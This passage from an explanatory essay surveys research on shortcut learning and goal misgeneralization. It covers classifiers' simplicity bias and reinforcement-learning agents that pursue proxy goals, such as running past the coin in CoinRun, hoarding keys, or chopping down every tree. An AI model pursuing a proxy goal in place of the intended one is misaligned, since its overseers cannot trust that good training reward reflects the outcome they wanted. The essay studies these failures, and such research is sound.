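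Later research supports that caution. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found on partly artificial data that networks can move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, if the complex feature improves the fit enough. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the digits and photographs again and reports a way to find networks that use the photograph. Networks therefore ignore the harder feature completely only under particular training conditions, and some changes to the procedure can prevent this. However, two common remedies that Shah and colleagues tried, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, did not make the networks use the complex features.

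Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and that it's easier to say what the features are when the researchers put them there. This is why these experiments use artificial data.

### Telling in advance which feature will win

The claim that networks use available features needs a measure of availability that doesn't depend on which features they end up using. Otherwise, the claim is true by definition. Amplification and pixel area are such measures, but they apply only when the researcher controls the data.

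Hermann and Lampinen tested which features can be read from a network before any training. They made 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. They passed these through networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to read each property from the network's internal state. Color was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. In one layer of an untrained network called AlexNet, the decoder could identify the color perfectly.

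Next they trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties predicted the label equally well. When the two were color and shape, the decoder could read color almost perfectly after training, and shape much less well. When they were shape and texture, it read shape better. In both types of network they tested, the properties ranked in the same order before and after training. In some layers of AlexNet, the less readable property was even harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. A decoder measures what information a network retains, which is not quite the same as what information the network uses to classify pictures.

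Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested directly which features networks use. Their training pictures showed simple objects whose color, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any of these four properties (cues) gave the right answer. The test pictures included every combination of the cues. A network that used only color would score 100% when the researchers graded its answers by color, and 33.3%, the chance rate for three classes, when they graded by any other cue.

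They trained three very different types of network ten times each, from different random starting weights. The networks favored color every time, and it scored close to 100%. Two of the types used only color, while the third, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When color was left out of the set of tied cues, the networks favored size. They measured the difficulty of each cue by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn it by itself.

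| Cue | Weights needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The networks used the cues in this same order, although other solutions existed. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to use shape on data where only shape gave the right answer. They then disturbed the weights by varying amounts and retrained the networks on the tied pictures. The networks still used shape after small disturbances but switched to color after larger ones.

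The result was less extreme for photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age always varied together, all three types of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these three cues did not fully explain the networks' perfect accuracy on those photographs, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabeled cue.

These rankings depend on the images. Shape ranked above texture in Hermann and Lampinen's data, but according to Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on ordinary photographs rely mostly on texture and classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. How available a feature is depends on both the dataset and the network, so no single ranking holds in every case.

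Recent work has adopted the concept but has not settled how to measure it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses the definitions of predictivity and availability from Hermann and colleagues, but notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its own measure of availability rises when a shortcut is more closely correlated with the label, so in practice availability and predictivity are not fully separate. The measure can also miss a second shortcut that the network learns later than the first. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) objects that earlier measures of the preference for simple functions all needed carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequencies. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a feature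 as a shortcut only relative to another feature, if the model wrongly relies on it more, as measured on examples where the two conflict.

### Easy for a network, invisible to a person

Color and large objects are easy for people to notice, but networks can also favor features that people would not call obvious. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training picture of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every picture in a class got the same color at the same position, chosen to stand out from what was normally there. People who look at the changed pictures still see frogs and trucks.

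A ResNet-18 trained on the original pictures classified 94.01% of unaltered test pictures correctly. When trained on the altered pictures, it classified only 15.56% correctly, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. When Wu and colleagues moved the marked pixels onto other pictures, the network gave the answer that matched the pixel 72% of the time. The alteration also worked on networks with quite different designs, and on one that had learned to classify the original pictures before it was trained further on the altered ones.

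Predictivity may explain part of this, because the pixel predicted the label perfectly and the rest of the picture predicted it only very well. But a single pixel has the smallest possible area, so the result also limits what we can conclude from the circles and squares. A large area can make a feature available, but so can a fixed position with an unusual value. In both cases, a network needs very little computation to get from the input to the label. People judge simplicity differently, and a person asked for the simplest difference between a frog and a truck would not mention the color of one pixel.

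These experiments support a more definite prediction than underspecification does. When several features fit the training data, most copies of a network should rely mainly on the one that is easiest to compute from the input. Chance still makes copies vary around this shared tendency, as the 100 copies of BERT showed.

If goals behave like features, most agents trained on the box and camera would give the most weight to the same link in the chain. We could not tell which link by asking whether "improve the world" or "raise the reading" sounds simpler, because the answer depends on what the agent's inputs and network make easy to compute. Shah and colleagues' results with the 95% feature also suggest that an easier goal could persist even if it earned less reward than the harder one in some training rounds.

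## Why are easy features favored, and when does the preference end?

The experiments with circles and squares, or digits and photographs, show that networks favor features that are easy to compute, but they don't show why. The reason matters for predicting an agent's goals, because each explanation predicts different conditions under which the preference would end. Some researchers argue that once one feature has reduced the training error, little error remains to drive the learning of other features. Others point to how fast networks learn different patterns, or to how many bits it takes to describe a solution.

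### When the error runs out

Most classifiers train on a loss that depends on how confidently they give the right answer. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an output $f(x)$ whose sign is the network's guess, this *logistic loss* is

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),\qquad m=y\,f(x)$$

The *margin* $m$ is positive for a right answer and grows with the network's confidence. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss. Take a model with one weight for a shortcut feature and one for a core feature, $f(x)=w_s x_s+w_c x_c$. Each training example then pushes the core weight by an amount proportional to

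$$\frac{y\,x_c}{1+e^{m}}$$

Both features contribute to the margin in the denominator. Once the shortcut has made the margin large, the gradient on the core weight is close to zero, even if the core feature predicts every label.

Suppose $x_s=4y$ and $x_c=y$ in every training example, so both features predict $y$ perfectly but the shortcut is four times as large. Both weights start at zero. In the table, training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, which is very small.

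| Training time | Core weight without the shortcut | Core weight with the shortcut | Push on the core weight with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 0.0006 |

With the shortcut present, the core weight takes about a hundred times as long to reach 0.44 as it does without it. The shortcut's weight is always four times the core weight, and the shortcut feature is also four times as large as the core feature, so the shortcut supplies 16/17 of the margin. If the two features disagree on a new example, the model follows the shortcut.

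The name for this effect, *gradient starvation*, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

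$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

Strengthening one feature leaves the trained network less responsive to the other. They proved this for two classes and two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights.

Ordinary networks don't meet these conditions, so Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer or changing the optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

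Their remedy is to penalize large outputs, so that the network can't keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident in one feature. They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color also predicts the label. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Color matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. The penalized network had learned the shape, but it had also learned the color, since it did as badly as the ordinary one on images with no digit. These scores are optimistic because the researchers tuned every method's settings on the test images.

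Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows. Once it does, it has no error left to learn chess from. They object only to the network's failure to learn chess too, not to its learning the arrows.

### Features that networks learn but hardly use

Yet networks often learn the harder feature too. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. On test pictures, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. It rose to 94% when the researchers put the test birds on a plain grey background, without retraining the networks. Networks trained on grey backgrounds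 from the start reached 95.5%.

These networks had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, so they may already have been able to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a zero or one in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every picture wrong in the worst mismatched group. But a simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features could still identify the bottom image accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. The classifier was much less accurate for cars and trucks, where Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the photograph. When the top digit didn't match the label in just 1% of the training pictures, the classifier succeeded with cars and trucks too.

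Complete starvation therefore seems to require both a perfect shortcut and a large difference in difficulty. In the two-feature model above, the core feature's weight also keeps growing, and it has little effect only because the shortcut's weight is so much larger. Training a new last layer can correct this imbalance. Kirichenko and colleagues did so using a small set of pictures in which bird and background varied independently. On the standard version of Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, accuracy for the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

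Later studies have narrowed the claim, made in the original paper's title, that retraining the last layer is sufficient. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that the retrained models were still susceptible to shortcuts, even though the method can improve accuracy on the worst group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute the gains mainly to the balance of the new data. When the new data had the same imbalance as the original training set, retraining the last layer did no better than ordinary training. The network may contain the core feature, but it must be trained on examples that separate the two features before it relies on the core one.

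Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how many such examples it takes. Their labels followed a core rule, such as whether an even number of ten inputs were negative, and the shortcut was a simpler rule of the same kind on other inputs. They gave the network new examples throughout training. The network took longer to learn the core rule, sometimes much longer, when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. But even when the shortcut agreed with the core rule in 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the core rule perfectly. Separate groups of units handled the two rules, and the shortcut's group remained after the network had learned the core rule. When examples were limited, the delay led to worse final performance.

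A few training examples that contradict a shortcut don't always stop a model from preferring it, because the model can memorize them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a core feature that always gave the right label. Another was a shortcut, ten times as large, that gave the right label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and the noise to memorize the roughly 100 exceptions.

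The core feature alone would have given a perfect score, so a lack of information doesn't explain the failure. Puli and colleagues attribute it to a known property of logistic loss. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent moves toward the solution that achieves a fixed margin on every example with the smallest weights. A shortcut feature with large values needs only a small weight, so using it and memorizing the few exceptions can take smaller weights overall than using the core feature. Their proof requires many input dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, so it doesn't cover training sets with too many exceptions to memorize.

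If goals behave like these features, an agent that pursues the signal may still represent the outcome internally. Its behavior might then change after fairly little training on situations where the signal doesn't match the outcome, as long as the agent can't treat those situations as special cases.

### Which patterns a network learns first

Gradient starvation explains how a feature keeps its lead during training, but not why it was ahead in the first place. In the worked example, the shortcut led because it was larger. The kernel account extends this explanation based on size to features that aren't separate inputs.

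The *neural tangent kernel*, $k(x,x')$, measures how much a small update made for one example $x$ changes the output on another example $x'$. If examples that share a property strongly affect each other in this way, each update for one of them also helps with the rest, and the network learns the property fast. The kernel's *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output that training changes independently of each other, and the *eigenvalue* $\lambda_i$ of each pattern is its speed. With squared-error loss, the fraction of the error in pattern $i$ that remains after training time $t$ is

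$$e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

The two-feature model has the kernel $x_s x_s'+x_c x_c'$. If the features varied independently, the eigenvalues would be 16 for the shortcut feature and 1 for the core feature. At time 0.1, about 20% of the error in the shortcut pattern would remain, compared with about 90% of the error in the core pattern. This calculation is exact only if the kernel stays constant during training, as it does in the limit of an infinitely wide network.

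In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon explain why shortcuts tend to have large eigenvalues. They model the training data as clusters, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. A direction that points to a large cluster has a large eigenvalue, and shortcuts create large clusters because most examples fit them.

A faster start need not matter if training continues until the slower features have caught up. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculated how much influence each cluster has on the best linear predictor. If the centers of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is

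$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its center from zero, and $\sigma^2$ is the average spread within clusters. Suppose one cluster has 45% of the data and another has 5%, both at distance 1. If the spread is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the large cluster has over six times the influence. If the spread is 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98. The large cluster's advantage therefore persists after training when the data are noisy, but nearly vanishes when the examples in each cluster are almost identical.

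Hermann and colleagues also used a kernel to explain their experiments on availability. They assumed an infinitely wide two-layer network and tightly packed clusters, and simplified the kernel's formula. In their analysis, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features regardless of amplification. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha_i\mu_i$ of amplification and separation between the classes. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the ReLU network should be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.2 times the core feature's. But the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theory predicts the direction of the preference better than its size.

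The two analyses seem to disagree about linear networks, which Hermann and colleagues found nearly unbiased. Lim and colleagues object that real clusters are not tight, though their formula also gives no preference when the spread is close to zero. The linear model that Puli and colleagues trained strongly favored the shortcut, but it could use its 298 noise inputs to memorize exceptions, and the data in Hermann and colleagues' experiments contained nothing similar. Nonlinear units strengthen the preference, but a linear model can have it too if the data are noisy enough.

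Lim and colleagues also dispute that a preference for large margins is the main cause of shortcuts. Squared-error loss doesn't reward ever-larger margins, yet it still produces shortcuts in their model. Increasing the penalty on large outputs moves a linear network trained on logistic loss toward the squared-error solution. The penalty worked on Colored MNIST, but it may therefore fail elsewhere.

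Learning order explains only part of the preference for easy features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to output several features at once, so they didn't need to choose between them. Even after the networks had learned all the features, their internal states favored some over others, depending partly on complexity and on which they had learned first. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching the hard feature first narrows the gap between hard and easy features, but that learning order doesn't fully account for the gap.

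### Training or design?

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that most explanations attribute the preference for simple functions to the loss function or gradient descent. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues looked for this preference in untrained networks. They gave the networks random weights, recorded their outputs over a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of those outputs in several ways, including how well they could be compressed.

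Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with other units, such as sine functions, computed more complex functions as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections and layer normalization, both common in modern networks, biased networks toward simpler functions, while multiplying internal signals together, as language models do in their attention layers, biased them toward more complex ones. An untrained GPT-2 language model also produced fairly simple text, and changing the model's units changed how simple the text was.

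To see whether this affects shortcuts, Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits next to a colored band, where the label depended equally on the digit and the band's color. They trained every network with gradient descent but varied the type of unit and a multiplier on its input. With a small multiplier, which made untrained networks simple, the trained networks relied on the color. Accuracy on the digit was highest with an intermediate multiplier and fell again with a larger one. The preference for the easy feature therefore depends on the network's design, even when the training method is always gradient descent.

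This doesn't refute gradient starvation or the kernel account. The kernel depends on the network's design, and Teney and colleagues write that their results don't invalidate earlier work on gradient descent. Most of their tests used small networks. Gradient descent can also reach complex functions that random weights would almost never produce.

Recent work has left the dispute open. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) largely supports the design explanation, citing evidence that the share of weight settings that produce a given function falls exponentially as the function becomes more complex. If each extra bit of complexity halved that share, a function ten bits more complex would be about a thousand times rarer. *Deep lifts* (2026) lists evidence on both sides. Some studies find that this bias toward simple functions accounts for a significant part of what trained networks do. But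 Peleg and Hein found settings in which making a network wider helps gradient descent without helping a random search for weights that fit the data, and Alexander and colleagues found that gradient methods can beat random sampling at factoring matrices.

### Counting bits

A description-length account can predict when the preference ends without settling where it comes from. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels of $N$ pictures to somebody who already has the pictures. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels, then use extra bits to correct its predictions. The ideal learner picks the model $p$ with the smallest total:

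$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

The *description length* $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model. $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using the model instead of the true probabilities. $L(p)$ is fixed, but the total number of extra bits grows with the number of examples.

Suppose a shortcut costs 200 bits and has 0.10 excess bits per example, while the core solution costs 1,200 bits and has 0.02. Their totals are equal when

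$$N=\frac{1{,}200-200}{0.10-0.02}=12{,}500$$

The shortcut takes fewer bits in total below 12,500 examples, and the core solution takes fewer above that. The table also includes a third solution that takes 6,200 bits but fits the training source perfectly, perhaps by using details of the surroundings that differ elsewhere.

| Examples | Shortcut (bits) | Core solution (bits) | Solution using surroundings (bits) |
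|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,220 | 6,200 |
| 12,500 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 6,200 |
| 100,000 | 10,200 | 3,200 | 6,200 |
| 250,000 | 25,200 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,200 | 21,200 | 6,200 |

More data moves the learner toward the core solution up to a point, then past it. Marty and colleagues found both changes in their version of Colored MNIST, where the task was to tell whether a digit was at least 5. In one test, shape always indicated the right label and color did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on color when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger.

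In the other test, the shape matched the label only 85% of the time, and color alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge held one of 100 patterns, and each pattern determined whether red meant "at least 5" or the opposite. A network that memorized the patterns could work out every label from the pattern and the color. With a moderate amount of data the networks used the shape, but with more data they switched to the patterns and color.

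To predict these changes, the researchers needed to measure $L$ without looking at which feature a network chose. They scrambled all the features except one and trained networks on growing amounts of data. They then added up the excess bits the networks needed for new labels before they had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a solution is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Across all the task versions they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, because real networks can use two features at once. The networks were also very small, since the measurement requires training them from scratch many times.

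The method measures each feature with the others scrambled, so it leaves out interference between them. But in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a shortcut slowed the learning of the core rule even with unlimited data. The formula may therefore predict the switch too early when starvation is severe. Shah and colleagues' networks might be an example, because they kept using a feature that was right only 95% of the time even though perfect ones were available. Such a feature leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label. With 10,000 examples, the easy feature would remain the better choice only if a perfect but harder solution took at least 2,900 more bits to describe.

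If two solutions fit the data equally well, more data never reverses the preference for the simpler one. Suppose the shortcut in the example also had 0.02 excess bits per example. The totals would be $200+0.02N$ and $1{,}200+0.02N$, which differ by 1,000 bits whatever the value of $N$.

The four training rounds with the box and the camera are a tie of this kind. More rounds like them would still favor the goal with the shortest description, and the preference could switch only with rounds in which reward and outcome differ. We can't tell from the formula which goal has the shortest description, since $L$ depends on the learner as well as the goal. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can shorten the description of a complex solution by supplying part of it in advance. If pretraining cut the core solution in the example from 1,200 bits to 150, the core solution would be favored from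 the first training example.

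## Do reinforcement-learning agents choose goals as classifiers choose features?

Reinforcement-learning agents use much the same neural networks as classifiers, so they may choose between equally rewarded goals the way classifiers choose between equally predictive features. To test this, researchers train an agent on a task in which two goals earn the same reward, then change the task so that the goals require different behavior and observe which one the agent pursues.

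An agent that does badly in such a test may simply be lost, for instance because it memorized a sequence of moves that no longer works. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate this loss of skill from *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. Under the first, the agent was heading for some goal. Under the second, it was following a fixed rule that links what is in front of it to a move. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

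$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)>p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)$$

They checked the definition on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. The probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. The calculation is impractical in complex games, so in their main experiments the researchers instead proposed a goal that would explain the agent's behavior.

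### The coin and the end of the level

Most of these experiments use Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end of the level during training. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

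"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so this failure is underspecified rather than structural. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible. The coin may therefore have influenced them slightly, like the core features that classifiers learn but hardly use.

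In a second game the agent is a mouse in a maze, and the researchers always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. The trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly. Classifiers similarly kept using a feature that was right 95% of the time. But an agent that heads for the corner of a small region ends up near the cheese anyway, so it loses little reward by ignoring the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that a policy with the wrong goal can remain close to optimal if situations that distinguish the goals are rare enough in training.

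In a third game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner.

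Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why such a substitute, or *proxy*, may be easier to learn than the intended goal. It may depend on features that are simpler or that suit the network better, as in shortcut learning. It may also be *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so has more chances to learn from it. Picking up keys is denser than opening chests, and eating is denser than having descendants, which they use to explain why evolution produced humans who care more about food than about how many children they have. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not measure how hard each goal was to learn by itself, as Scimeca and colleagues did for color and shape. They inferred that "go right" was easier from the agent having learned it.

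The CoinRun agent could also have learned "go to the wall at the end" rather than "go right", so the researchers tested it on levels with an end wall that it could walk through. Their training method, PPO, uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is coming and whose predictions guide the actor's training. The actor walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, while the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The critic's predictions also hardly changed when the researchers removed the coin. The actor and the critic shared most of their network and trained on the same levels, yet the actor's moves fit "go right" and the critic's predictions fit "go to the wall". An agent's prediction of where reward comes from therefore need not match the goal it pursues.

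### Color, shape and the random seed

In the fourth experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so position was not a cue. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 trials where the agent could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers also relied on color over shape, so the agent's choice looks like the same bias.

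Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents. They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They therefore built a 5×5 maze with clearly visible objects in pure colors and no dead ends. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time, compared with 40 hours for the original.

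They trained 100 agents to find the yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each one in 1,000 new mazes. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference. The agents were competent, with a typical trained agent reaching an object in 4 steps, against 96 for random moves. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. If the agents simply cared more about color than shape, this change shouldn't matter, because neither red nor green is the yellow they were trained to find.

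The explanation lies in how a computer stores pictures. An agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is red plus green, so on a black background the objects appear as follows.

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
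| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green color channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer color. When the same agent has to choose between the yellow gem and a green line, it can detect both, and if it chooses the line, it seems to prefer shape.

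To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, because the colored textures in the original mazes could have made one channel more useful than the other. These agents' results for red and green lines were much more alike. When choosing directly between the two, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line ($R^2=0.56$).

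That leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization, since the line appears only in the red channel and the agents had no choice of channel, but about half the agents preferred a yellow line and half a red gem. The researchers write that they can't explain this.

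To look for rare behavior, the researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Only one agent was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random moves when both objects were lines with single-channel colors. These differences between agents are real, even though a search through so many measurements will always find something unusual. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so the sampling error in one agent's score is under two percentage points. A researcher who trained only five agents would have about a 1% chance of seeing a particular behavior that occurs in one agent in 500.

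This study connects the evidence on shortcut learning and underspecification in classifiers. The picture format, and perhaps the background textures, made some features easy for every agent to use, which led to a common preference, as in shortcut learning. Underspecification accounts for the cases where two channels served equally well and the one an agent used depended on the seed, as the differences between the copies of BERT did.

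Which feature agents usually prefer depends on the setup, as it does for classifiers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and blue rings, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When each object was given a single score per agent, the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape generally mattered more than color, whereas color mattered more in the yellow line test. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so the random seed may account for some of the differences between individual agents.

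### What an agent learns first

Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents to find one object and then a second. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object didn't have them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young reproduce this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training raises the values of the goal object's features until their sum reaches a target, and a more salient feature gets a larger share of each increase. Suppose the target is 1 and shape gains four times as much as color.

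| Training | Value of "cross" | Value of "red" | Value of "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Black cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

After the first stage, a black cross already has a value of 0.80 because of its shape. This leaves little for "black" to gain, and it ends up with a fifth of the value it would have had without the earlier training. This is gradient starvation across two stages of training, a comparison Brown and Young also make. In this example, the agent would still prefer a red cross (1.16) to a black one (1.00), even though the black cross was its most recent goal. However, a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices nearly as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation in those choices.

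An agent's goal can also change while the task stays the same. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy always leaves several standing. According to the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent at first chopped trees no matter how many remained. As training continued, it learned to chop only when more than six were left. The researchers ran the experiment 256 times, and the pattern seems reproducible.

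In the tree world, the agent never stops learning, so training and deployment are the same. The agent dropped the simple goal once it began to reduce reward, but by then the agent had wiped out the trees. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that the agent recovered only because the trees eventually grew back. It also describes how much the researchers adjusted their examples to get clear results. In an earlier version of the tree world, the agent also had to collect shields, and it typically failed to learn even that. In a related game, the researchers had to make the monsters faster than the agent, because otherwise the agent ran away from them instead of collecting shields. These experiments show that agents can learn the wrong goal, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

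The forum post's conjecture is that agents learn the simplest goal that works in training, because more settings of the weights produce that goal than produce more complex ones. A commenter replies that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. Researchers have the same disagreement about classifiers.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give this trade-off a mathematical form. For an idealized learner that has seen $n$ episodes, they rank policies by

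$$F=nG+\lambda\log n$$

and the learner favors the policy with the lowest $F$. The *regret* $G$ is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The complexity $\lambda$ is lower if a larger range of weights gives nearly the same performance. A complex policy replaces a simple one at the number of episodes $n^*$ where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}}-\lambda_{\text{simple}}}{G_{\text{simple}}-G_{\text{complex}}}$$

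Suppose the complexities differ by 20. The switch comes after about 3,200 episodes if the simple policy loses 0.05 of reward per episode, and after about 43,000 if it loses 0.005. If it loses nothing, the switch never comes, as in the description-length account of classifiers.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on another task in which a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. During training, the agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top left corner, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out exactly how their idealized learner relates to gradient descent, so the agreement is evidence for the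 general pattern rather than for particular switching points.

### Agents generate their own data

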